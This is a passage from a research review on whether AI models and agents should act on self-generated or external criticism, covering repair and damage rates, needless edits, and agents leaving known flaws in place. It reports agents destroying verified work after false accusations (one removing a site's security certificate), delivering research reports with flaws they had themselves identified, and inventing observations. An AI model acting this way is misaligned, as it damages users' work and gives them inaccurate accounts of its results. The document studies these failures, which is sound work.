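Acting on feedback is more likely to help when the feedback is complete and correct. In ordinary self-refinement, the model writes the list itself, and some of the errors on it don't exist. If most of the listed errors are false, a model that lists them and then leaves its draft alone can end up with better work than one that acts on every item. Whether revising helps overall depends on how often it fixes a wrong draft and how often it damages a correct one.

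### The arithmetic of repeated revision

Let *p* be the share of drafts that are right before a round, *a* the repair rate and *b* the damage rate. After the round, the right drafts are the ones that were right and survived, plus the wrong ones that the model repaired:

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

Accuracy stops changing when repairs and damage balance, so that (1 − *p*)*a* = *pb*. This happens at

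*p*\* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

In one experiment, a round of revision fixed 4.1% of wrong drafts (*a* = 0.041) and made 42.4% of right drafts wrong (*b* = 0.424). If half the drafts start out right and these rates hold, 0.5 × 0.576 + 0.5 × 0.041, or about 31%, are right after one round. After a second round, 21% are right, and accuracy eventually settles near 9%. It would settle there from any starting point, so more accurate first drafts would only lose more accuracy.

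In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) use the same balance point to judge whether another round is worthwhile. If *p* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*), another round does harm on average. When a model's drafts are right 90% of the time, revision helps on average only if the damage rate is less than a ninth of the repair rate.

The formula fits some real data well. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both rates over one round for eight older models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close, and changing a model's starting accuracy did not change its final accuracy. The models saw only the question and their last answer, with no critique.

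But the formula treats all wrong drafts as equally repairable. It implies that a model will eventually get everything right if it never damages a right answer, which is what Yang and colleagues found when they added an oracle. The solvers in the feedback friction experiment couldn't lose a right answer either, yet they levelled off below their targets. The easy repairs come first, so *a* shrinks as the rounds go on. The formula is therefore probably most reliable over the first round or two.

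### Repairing programs that have no bug

The rates in the example come from Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026). *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* used 20 randomly chosen competitive programming problems and 40 submitted C++ programs for each, some right and some wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct repeatedly looked for bugs in each program, seeing only the latest version each time. With targeted edits, the model named the most important bug, if any, and replaced a few lines, while with whole-file edits it wrote out the entire corrected program. Hidden tests, 23 per problem on average, determined whether each version was right.

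The table gives the rates at temperature zero, averaged over all the rounds of a run.

| Model and type of edit | Repair rate, program right at start | Damage rate, program right at start | Repair rate, program wrong at start | Damage rate, program wrong at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, targeted | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini, whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen, targeted | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
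| Qwen, whole file | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |

Damage exceeded repair in every case except when Gemini rewrote whole files that started out wrong. The rates were lower with more randomness, but targeted edits still did at least ten times as much damage as repair.

When a run starts with a correct program, the only errors the model can repair are ones it has just introduced. Qwen's 4.1% repair rate therefore measures how often it fixed its own new errors. It repaired only 0.4% of programs that were wrong from the start, so the example above overstates its accuracy. With separate rates for programs that started right and programs that started wrong, accuracy would fall from 50% to 29% and then 18%. These figures are also projections, because the real runs at temperature zero ended as soon as a program recurred.

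Targeted edits often ended in a cycle. In one, Gemini alternated between *l* − *k* and *l* − *k* + 1 as the length of a piece of text, each time explaining that the code calculated the length incorrectly. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that rewriting the whole file lets a model keep the logic consistent, whereas a small edit in one place can require another elsewhere. A model that rewrites the whole file can also easily copy the program without changing anything.

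They then looked for an internal signal behind the editing. They asked Qwen whether each program contained a bug and compared its activations when it was at least 90% sure of a yes with those when it was at least 90% sure of a no. The difference gave a direction they could add to or subtract from the activations. Subtracting it stopped the edits, so all the correct programs stayed correct but none of the wrong ones were fixed. When they added it, Qwen wrote that a working program "is correct and contains a bug". When they subtracted it, Qwen overlooked the misspelling in a program that printed "Hello, Word!".

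The signal appears whether or not the bug is real, because the researchers defined it by the model's judgment rather than by the tests. Weakening the signal makes a model edit less, but doesn't make it better at choosing what to edit.

These rates may not apply well to self-refinement. Both models are weak by current standards, and their prompts contained only the program, not the problem it was supposed to solve, which a model refining its own work would have. A model that has to guess what a program is for will naturally find faults that aren't there.

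### Reviews by newer models

Models that do know the requirement also reject correct work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that models rejected more correct programs when they had to explain the fault and propose a fix than when they gave only a verdict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. These models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 16.0% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag calculated that the models in the original study had averaged 41.9% and 60.7%.

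Some of the rejected programs did contain defects. Farrag searched for inputs on which the supposedly correct programs failed, and found defects in 79 of them. Correcting the labels lowered the false rejection rates to 3.7% and 5.9%. The search concentrated on programs that reviewers had rejected, so it may have missed defects in the ones they accepted.

Farrag also ran the proposed fixes. When the program really was faulty, 93.1% of the fixes passed the tests. When the program was correct according to the corrected labels, 28.9% of the fixes broke it or did not run, though that figure is based on 121 edits and could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%.

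Together, these results give a repair rate of about 92% and a damage rate of about 1.7%. If 10 of 100 programs were faulty, acting on every rejection would repair about nine and break one or two, even though more than a third of the rejections would be false alarms. At these rates, revision would do more harm than good only if more than about 98% of the programs were already correct. A list can therefore contain many false errors and still be worth following, provided that the model seldom breaks anything when it acts on them.

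These were short functions with planted bugs, which are easier to find and fix than most faults in a long draft. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* reports that Self-Refine improves code style but does not reliably make the code work on a harder set of programming problems.

### False accusations against finished work

The damage rate can be far higher when an agent has no way to check a complaint. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 14 recent models on 365 tasks in which the work was already correct and verified. The models then saw a message or file that falsely attributed a later problem to that work. They could not access the facts that would disprove the claim, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work in 12.5% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%.

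In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, then removed it and took the site's secure service offline. The stronger models typically failed this way. In 59% of the runs where Claude Opus 5 did damage, it had first cited the evidence that supported the existing work. Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made the change.

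False alarms had a very different effect in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents 20 requests in a row on the same software project, and told GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra that some correct submissions, chosen at random, had failed verification. About 98% of the needless repair rounds left the work passing. When the work had actually failed, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired about 30% of its failures in one round. With a repair rate of 30% and a damage rate of 2% per round, the share of work that passes would settle at about 94%.

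The same model thus did serious damage in Mao and colleagues' experiment and almost none in Cuadron and Gupta's. The most likely reason is that Cuadron and Gupta's agents could run the code and see that it worked, while Mao and colleagues had deliberately ruled out any such check. Cuadron and Gupta also told their agents only that verification had failed, whereas many of Mao and colleagues' accusations named a culprit and came from someone in authority.

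Neither experiment used a list that the model had written about its own work. The closest condition in Mao and colleagues' study put the false accusation in an invented history presented as the agent's own, and this did less harm than most other sources. When the accusation appeared in project files, agents both accepted the blame and did damage in 39.7% of runs, the highest rate for any source. A model's own complaints about its work may therefore be less dangerous than complaints from elsewhere.

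### Agreement that a fault exists

A request to find and fix errors implies that there are some, and models may accept this. Farrag mentions this as a possible reason why models edit correct code, but did not test it. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing it in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. They gave agents 200 reports of real bugs that had already been fixed. The agents should have left the code alone, apart from tests and documentation, but across five models they made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

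The wording of the request made a large difference, as this table of how often the agents left the fixed code alone shows.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is absent | 80.5% | 88.5% |

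Under the last two instructions, Sonnet recognised that the bug was gone about equally often (79.5% and 81.0%), but it often edited the code anyway unless the instruction made clear that changing nothing was acceptable. More reasoning barely helped GPT-5.4 mini. Gloaguen and colleagues call this "task-level sycophancy", meaning that the agent goes along with the assumption behind the request instead of questioning it. Unnecessary edits are not always harmful, so their figures don't measure how often the agents damaged the code.

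Agreement with the request can't be the whole explanation. Wang-Lin and colleagues told models that the program might or might not contain bugs, and what to write if they found none, but the models still damaged correct programs. Jin and Chen suggest another cause. Among the reasons models gave for rejecting correct code, 14.1% were requirements that nobody had set and 13.2% were supposed boundary errors, such as using "less than" where "less than or equal to" belongs. Boundary errors are common in real programs, and models may treat that general risk as proof that a particular program has one.

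### Criticism of an earlier version

A critique can also be out of date by the time the model acts on it. In Self-Refine, earlier critiques stay in the context, so a criticism of the first draft is still there after the model has fixed the problem in the second.

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of such outdated evidence. For each of 27 short Python tasks, they gave the model a correct program and asked it to revise, with permission to return the program unchanged. Each condition had 135 trials. Qwen2.5-14B broke the program 4 times with an up-to-date test report and 34 times with a report of failures from an earlier, wrong version. Qwen2.5-7B broke it 5 times with the up-to-date report and 12 times with the outdated one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

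One task was a cipher that should shift each letter by 4 places. The wrong version shifted letters by 12, and the right version had corrected this to 4. Given the old report, Qwen2.5-7B changed the 4 back to 12 in all five of its trials.

A request to revise can do harm even when the accompanying text contains no criticism. When Gao and colleagues replaced the old report with neutral text of the same length, the larger model still broke 17 of the 135 programs, and the remaining difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

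Their remedy is to label each piece of evidence with a code computed from the exact program it describes. If the program has changed since, the codes no longer match, and the system must rerun the tests before the model can use the result. The same principle would apply to essays, where the model should rewrite or discard its list of faults after each revision.

### Tests, saved versions and stopping rules

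The most direct safeguard is to require a test that fails on the current version before the model may change it. Models don't reliably run such a test unprompted. When Farrag had a GPT-6.2 Astra coding agent review programs it was allowed to run, the agent still rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of these it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that, which can show that the fix works but not that the original was broken.

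Mao and colleagues tested a similar rule, under which an agent had to present new, checkable evidence before it deleted or reversed work it had already verified. For GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, this cut the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2%. The share fell to 11.9% when destructive actions were blocked until the agent cited such evidence or a user reconfirmed the action. Every accusation in these tests was false, so the results don't show how many justified repairs the same rules would prevent.

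Gloaguen and colleagues did find that caution can leave needed fixes undone. They tested GPT-5.4 mini on 150 programs that still needed work because an earlier fix was incomplete or incorrect. Telling the model to change nothing if the bug was absent raised the share of cases in which it left the code alone from 77.3% to 93.6%. A bug that no longer appears in one test may still be there. Tests are also an imperfect way to find unnecessary changes. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that about 11% of the code in agents' patches was unneeded. Agents that audited their own patches found only about a third of this code but made few mistakes. Removing code with the help of tests found about two-thirds but was less precise.

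Keeping the earlier version limits the damage from a bad revision. When Gao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-7B revise three times with up-to-date test reports, 85.3% of its runs produced a correct program at some point, but only 69.3% ended with one. In a later experiment, the system accepted a revision only if it passed a further set of tests, and otherwise kept the last good version. This safeguard reduced the number of correct programs the model broke from 13 of 135 to none, but it also reduced the number of incorrect programs the model repaired from 100 of 135 to 93. The benefit is less certain because the 13 broken programs came from only three tasks.

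Saving an earlier version helps only if there is a way to tell which version is better, and the model's own judgment is a poor guide. When Gao and colleagues simulated stopping as soon as Qwen2.5-7B marked its program as finished, 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. Also requiring programs to pass the available tests reduced this to 2.4%. Essays and other open-ended work have no such tests, so it is safer to keep both drafts and let a person choose.

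Someone who runs the loop can also measure the repair rate *a* and the damage rate *b* on a sample of tasks with known answers, and stop revising once the expected accuracy exceeds the balance point, *a*/(*a* + *b*). Sometimes this means not revising at all. On the Game of 24, DeepSeek-R1's balance point was about 43%, and 84.7% of its first answers were already right.

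## Do current AI agents act on the problems they notice?

Most of the experiments so far gave a model one short answer or program to revise. AI agents take on longer jobs, in which they click through websites, run code or order laboratory tests, and any of these steps can reveal that something has gone wrong. Agents therefore have more chances to notice a problem and to carry on without fixing it. Studies from 2026 disagree about whether noticing a problem or acting on it is harder, partly because they count very different things as noticing.

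### Doubts that change nothing

For *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built 125 kinds of interactive CAPTCHA, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. The agent sees a screenshot, clicks or drags something, sees the result in a new screenshot, and presses "Verify" when it thinks it has finished. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 16 models, solved 74.1%, and Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, solved 32.0%.

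Ding and colleagues collected 293 failed attempts by three models whose full reasoning they could read (Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B). They traced each failure to one wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged how far the model got toward giving up that belief. The shares are cumulative, so each includes the attempts that got further. The model at least doubted the belief in 89.4% of the attempts, worked out the right alternative in 19.8%, dropped the belief in 7.5%, and corrected it in 6.5%. The table shows where the attempts stopped.

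| How far the model got | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never doubted the wrong belief | 31 | 10.6% |
| Doubted it, but did not reason out the right alternative | 204 | 69.6% |
| Reasoned out the right alternative, but kept the wrong belief | 36 | 12.3% |
| Dropped it for another wrong belief | 3 | 1.0% |
| Corrected it | 19 | 6.5% |

The 19 corrections came too late to help. In almost all of them, the model recognised its error only when the screen showed that it could no longer solve the puzzle, for example because a wrong move had ended the game.

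In one task that Kimi K3 failed, a red crate sat on a stack of coloured blocks. Four arrows each moved the crate one square, the crate fell whenever there was nothing under it, and the agent had to tap the block where the crate would land. Kimi K3 mistook a three-square purple container for a two-square one and settled on the teal block. Later in its reasoning, it worked out the landing square again, wrote "CONCLUSION FLIPS" and correctly named the blue block. But it had also placed the blue block one level too low, which seemed to rule that block out, so it went back to teal and submitted it.

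The table counts this as keeping a wrong belief despite having found the right answer, but Kimi K3 did act on its doubt. It checked the new answer against its reading of the picture, and the answer failed the check because Kimi K3 had misread the picture twice.

Other cases fit the inflexibility view better. In a puzzle about a falling block, a model calculated the right landing cell and stated it as its conclusion, but submitted its first choice because it was unsure how far the block would fall. Models also made up support for their beliefs. In 74% of the failures, the model reported a detail that was not in the screenshot, and in 66% it relied on an invented rule about how such puzzles work. Qwen3.8-Max had to find three toys behind a cylinder. It correctly suspected that a purple ball didn't count because it was on top of the cylinder, but then wrote, "I recall in these toy CAPTCHAS,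 stacking doesn't happen", and included the ball.

Ding and colleagues conclude that models use long reasoning to defend a wrong belief instead of checking it. Among the 36 attempts in which the model found the right answer and rejected it, 86% contained an invented observation, compared with 55% of the 31 attempts in which it showed no doubt. But a single invention was enough for an attempt to count, so longer attempts had more chances to include one, and the attempts without doubt were probably shorter. More reasoning also helps some models. Claude Sonnet 5.5's success rate rose from 29.6% at the lowest reasoning effort setting to 74.4% at the highest, while Gemini 3.8 Flash gained almost nothing.

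The 6.5% understates how often models correct themselves in general, because the sample contains only failures and leaves out attempts where a model noticed a misreading in time and solved the puzzle. A single mention of the right alternative counted as doubt, even though half of the failed attempts ran to more than about 11,600 tokens of reasoning. The 89.4% is therefore too high as a measure of how often models noticed a problem, since it includes some that hardly did.

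Only a simpler analysis of causes is available for the strongest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Misreading the screen was the deciding cause in 57.1% of their 380 failures. It accounted for 85 of 129 failures even on tasks that showed the models the result of every action, because feedback cannot correct a model that misreads the feedback too.

### Flaws that agents report and leave in place

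Research agents provide a clearer test because they write their criticisms down. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents using eight different models worked on 100 tasks based on published scientific papers. Each agent received an open question and an account of what was already known. It then planned a study, searched the literature, ran experiments, analysed the results, wrote a report and reviewed it. Six of the models ran in the agent program Claude Code: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5 mini ran in Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Gemini CLI. Another AI agent searched the records of all 800 runs, including the code and logs, for 45 kinds of failure.

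In 660 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a severe flaw when it reviewed its work, then delivered the report without fixing it. Fei and colleagues call this "uncorrected self-awareness", and it was the most common failure.

In one run, the agent tested whether a simple model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than a neural network. It reported that the simple model did better by 22.4%. But the network had barely learned anything. It explained under 8% of the variation in the data, while the agent itself gave more than 60% as typical. In its review, the agent wrote that the network was "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "therefore uninterpretable". It also asked for a comparison with a very simple forecast, which would have taken about one line of code. The agent never made that comparison, and its abstract still opened with the 22.4% result.

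This example separates monitoring from control much better than the lily-pad riddle, where o4-mini had not noticed its mistake. Here the agent named the fault, explained why it mattered, and proposed a fix it was able to make, but did not change anything.

Claude Sonnet 5 similarly praised a method but did not use it. While working on a question about trade, it found the paper behind the task and called its approach "a well-defined, replicable design". The paper measured how far countries specialise in particular exports, then compared the changes over time with a suitable statistical model. Claude Sonnet 5 used neither the measure nor the model. Instead, it calculated China's share of the value added in two industries and looked for a break in the trend. Its conclusion still pointed in the same direction as the paper's, and the run received full marks. An evaluation of the final answer alone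 would have missed the change of method. But a researcher may have good reasons to choose a different method, so this is weaker evidence of a failure than the broken network is.

Some of the other cases can also be read more charitably. One agent had six problems to solve, and its score was the average of its improvements over published results. After four attempts, its average was −2.03, mainly because it scored −12.1 on one problem. The agent wrote that this problem was the dominant one, tried once more, decided that the data did not allow a better result, and spent its remaining effort on a problem where it was already ahead. That raised the average only to −1.96, whereas halving the −12.1 would have raised it by one point. Fei and colleagues treat this as a correct diagnosis followed by the wrong response. But the agent had earlier improved its score on the same problem from −56.5 to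 −12.1, so it had acted on the diagnosis for some time before it gave up.

The 82.5% is the share of runs in which the agent left at least one severe flaw uncorrected, however many others it fixed, not the share of flaws left uncorrected. Fei and colleagues are less confident in the categories that depend on judging an agent's thinking. The AI judge agreed well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs (κ = 0.75 across all the failure types), but they don't report its agreement on this failure type alone. Some agents may also have had too little time or too few tokens left to make repairs. In 502 runs (62.8%), the final review failed to catch a serious error.

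Fei and colleagues argue that the models are at fault, not the programs that run them, since the same failures appeared in all eight combinations. Their design can't really establish this, because each model ran in only one agent program, and every run followed the same sequence, which ended with a review and didn't require the agent to change the report afterwards. They suggest that a system could reject a report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim. They did not test this, but it is sensible because it would make revision a condition for finishing the task.

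### Evidence that agents ignore

Experimental results can contradict an agent even when it hasn't listed any errors. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes an April 2026 study by N. M. Anoop Krishnan, Kevin Jablonka and colleagues of how agents reasoned through 619 chemistry tasks. In one kind of task, the agent had to identify the chemicals in an unknown solution by ordering tests. Some tests were simulated and others used real equipment. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks and made claims without any evidence in 53%. They changed their output in response to contradictory evidence 26% of the time.

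By these figures, agents fail to use contrary results more often than they use them. It would help to know how often agents met contrary evidence, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to change. The study tested three language models, each in two kinds of agent. One kind only had tools, and the other also had to explain its approach before and after using them. The study did not cover agents built on reasoning models, so it is a poor guide to the strongest current agents.

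Science News also describes a video in which ChatGPT predicts that a pen held at both ends will tilt when the person holding it lets go of one end. The pen stays level, but ChatGPT reports that it saw the pen rotate "exactly as expected". This is only an anecdote, but it closely resembles the invented observations in the CAPTCHA puzzles.

### Human trial and error

Krishnan contrasts the agents with human scientists, who test a hypothesis and change their minds as needed. Fei and colleagues write that a human researcher who finds a broken baseline has to fix it before publication. These descriptions idealize human research, and Fei and colleagues did not test people on their tasks.

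*TEC* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared people with models on a simpler task, answering factual questions by searching the web. Forty-six people, mostly university students, worked on 58 questions. After a wrong answer, they watched a replay of their own browsing, chose a diagnosis and a plan from a form, and tried again. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-8B, also reflected on each failure before retrying. Both groups had up to five attempts.

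The best agent, based on GPT-4o mini, answered 58.6% of the questions correctly on the first attempt, and people answered 56.6%. People went on to solve 74.5% of the questions they first got wrong, while the agent solved 50.0% (12 of 24) of those it had missed. After each failure, people's searches moved further in meaning from the original question, whereas the models mostly reworded theirs.

For example, one question was who first sang "Smoke Gets in Your Eyes". A participant answered Gertrude Niesen, who made an early recording. The participant then realised the question might mean the first performance and found Tamara Drasin, who sang it on Broadway in 1933. A model that received search results but could not browse freely went back and forth between Niesen and "Tamara" for five attempts and never gave the surname.

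People were also better than models at revising short answers in Tao and colleagues' experiment. But Zhang and colleagues chose questions that an earlier AI system, WebGPT, had failed, which may have favoured people. They also had no group that retried without reflecting, so the comparison can't show how much diagnosing the error helped beyond searching again. Both models are far behind current ones, so the result mainly shows how small models of that generation handled failure.

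### Failures that no alarm reports

In other settings, agents seem quite able to fix a problem once something draws their attention to it. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) studied agents that write programs and then leave them to run on their own. Each program either played one of three computer games, adjusted the capacity of a simulated online service, or compiled a daily report from several apps. The agents tested and improved their programs until the programs scored well. Many agents also had to write checks that would run alongside the program and raise an alarm if one of its assumptions stopped holding.

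The researchers then changed the environment in ways the agents had not seen. In the submarine game Seaquest, one program rescued divers, and one of its checks confirmed that the number on board rose by one when it reached a diver. After the change, the divers swam away from the submarine. The program never reached another diver, so the check never ran. Rescues fell to zero, and no alarm went off.

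In programs written by Codex, running the model GPT-6.1 Sol, the checks missed 52% of the failures in Seaquest, 55% in a second game, 64% in the online service and 89% in the daily reports. They caught every failure only in the third game, which had just eight. Where the program could observe its own results, a one-line rule could raise an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number. This rule missed only 7% to 9% of the failures in Seaquest, the second game and the online service.

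Cao and colleagues then called the agent back to its failed program without telling it what had changed. Among failures that had raised no alarm, Codex repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in the daily reports. Some of these programs had no checks. A repair counted if the program regained at least half of its original score, which is lenient, but the repaired Seaquest programs averaged 81% of their original performance, up from 5%.

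Codex did about as well when the call contained only a bare alert, or no information at all, as when it contained a report from the running program. This is probably because the agent could run the program in the changed environment and find the fault itself, much as Claude Sonnet 4.6 could when it learned only that its code had failed. Models revising essays or specialist advice usually can't test their work this way, and a detailed critique from someone who knows the requirements helps them far more.

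Missing alarms greatly reduced performance in simulated ten-day deployments. When nobody called the agent, the Seaquest programs that failed achieved 35% of what they would have achieved without the change. This rose to 46% when the programs' own checks could call the agent, and to 86% when the agent was called on the day of the change. Replacing Codex with a hypothetical agent that made perfect repairs, while keeping the same checks, added only one percentage point to the 46%.

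"Noticing" here, however, depended on checks the model had written in advance, for changes it could not foresee, rather than on the model reading its own work. The model was absent when the checks failed. When Codex looked at records of the runs afterwards, it judged that the program was failing in 94% of the failed Seaquest episodes, and wrongly made that judgment in only 9% of the episodes with harmless changes.

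Codex also wrote much better checks when told what they were for. The original Seaquest instructions omitted that an alarm would call the agent back. When Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that only a failed check would do so, the share of failures that new programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to zero in the daily reports. All 16 new Seaquest programs now checked that rescues kept happening. Three open models given the same explanation, Qwen3.8-27B, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Gemma 4 31B, still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

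Mistral Medium 3.5 and Gemma 4 31B mostly failed to repair the online service even when called, although they did well on the daily reports. A better alarm alone would have helped them very little with the online service.

### Plans that agents carry out

*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence that Claude Opus 5.5 mostly follows its own plans. If agents routinely failed to act on what they know, they should fail to do this too. The benchmark's 52 tasks come from the records of real laboratories. The agent receives a laboratory's data and conclusions up to some point, then designs further experiments within a budget. A second agent returns the results, which it takes from the laboratory's records or calculates from them. The tasks are hard. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 45.0 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 40.2.

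Before each run, Claude Opus 5.5 read the files and wrote a plan. Wan and Zhu compared these plans with the important decisions in each task and with the scores the agent later earned on them.

| What the plan included | Share of the available score earned in the run |
|---|---|
| The full decision | 87% |
| Only the general principle | 66% |
| Nothing about the decision | 62% |

Wan and Zhu report a "knowing-doing gap" because the agent lost some of the score even on decisions it had planned in full. But there were only 11 such decisions, and in 9 of them the agent carried out its plan and lost the score later, when it interpreted the results or wrote the report. So at most two of the losses came from failing to carry out the plan.

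The 62% also shows that a plan is an incomplete guide to behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 made many good decisions it had not written down beforehand, just as models sometimes correct an error without mentioning it. The decisions a model can state in full before it starts are probably also easier, which would explain part of their higher scores.

One possible reason agents follow plans but leave faults in their reports is that an agent starting a plan has no finished work to change. An agent that finds a fatal flaw in its report has already written the abstract, and the old claim stays there unless the agent changes it. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

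When Claude Opus 5.5 failed completely, it was usually because it had not questioned its own judgments enough. Of its 16 runs that scored zero on tasks requiring experiments, 7 failed because it accepted an explanation without testing it, and another 4 because it chose a procedure on weak early evidence. In one task, a test for sugar in oysters gave readings about 30% too low. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but it never tested the one-microlitre sample transfer, which delivered only about 70% of the intended amount and caused the whole error. A larger budget would seldom have helped, since 13 of 21 failed runs had more than a tenth of their budget left, and doubling the budget turned only two of the 21 into passes.
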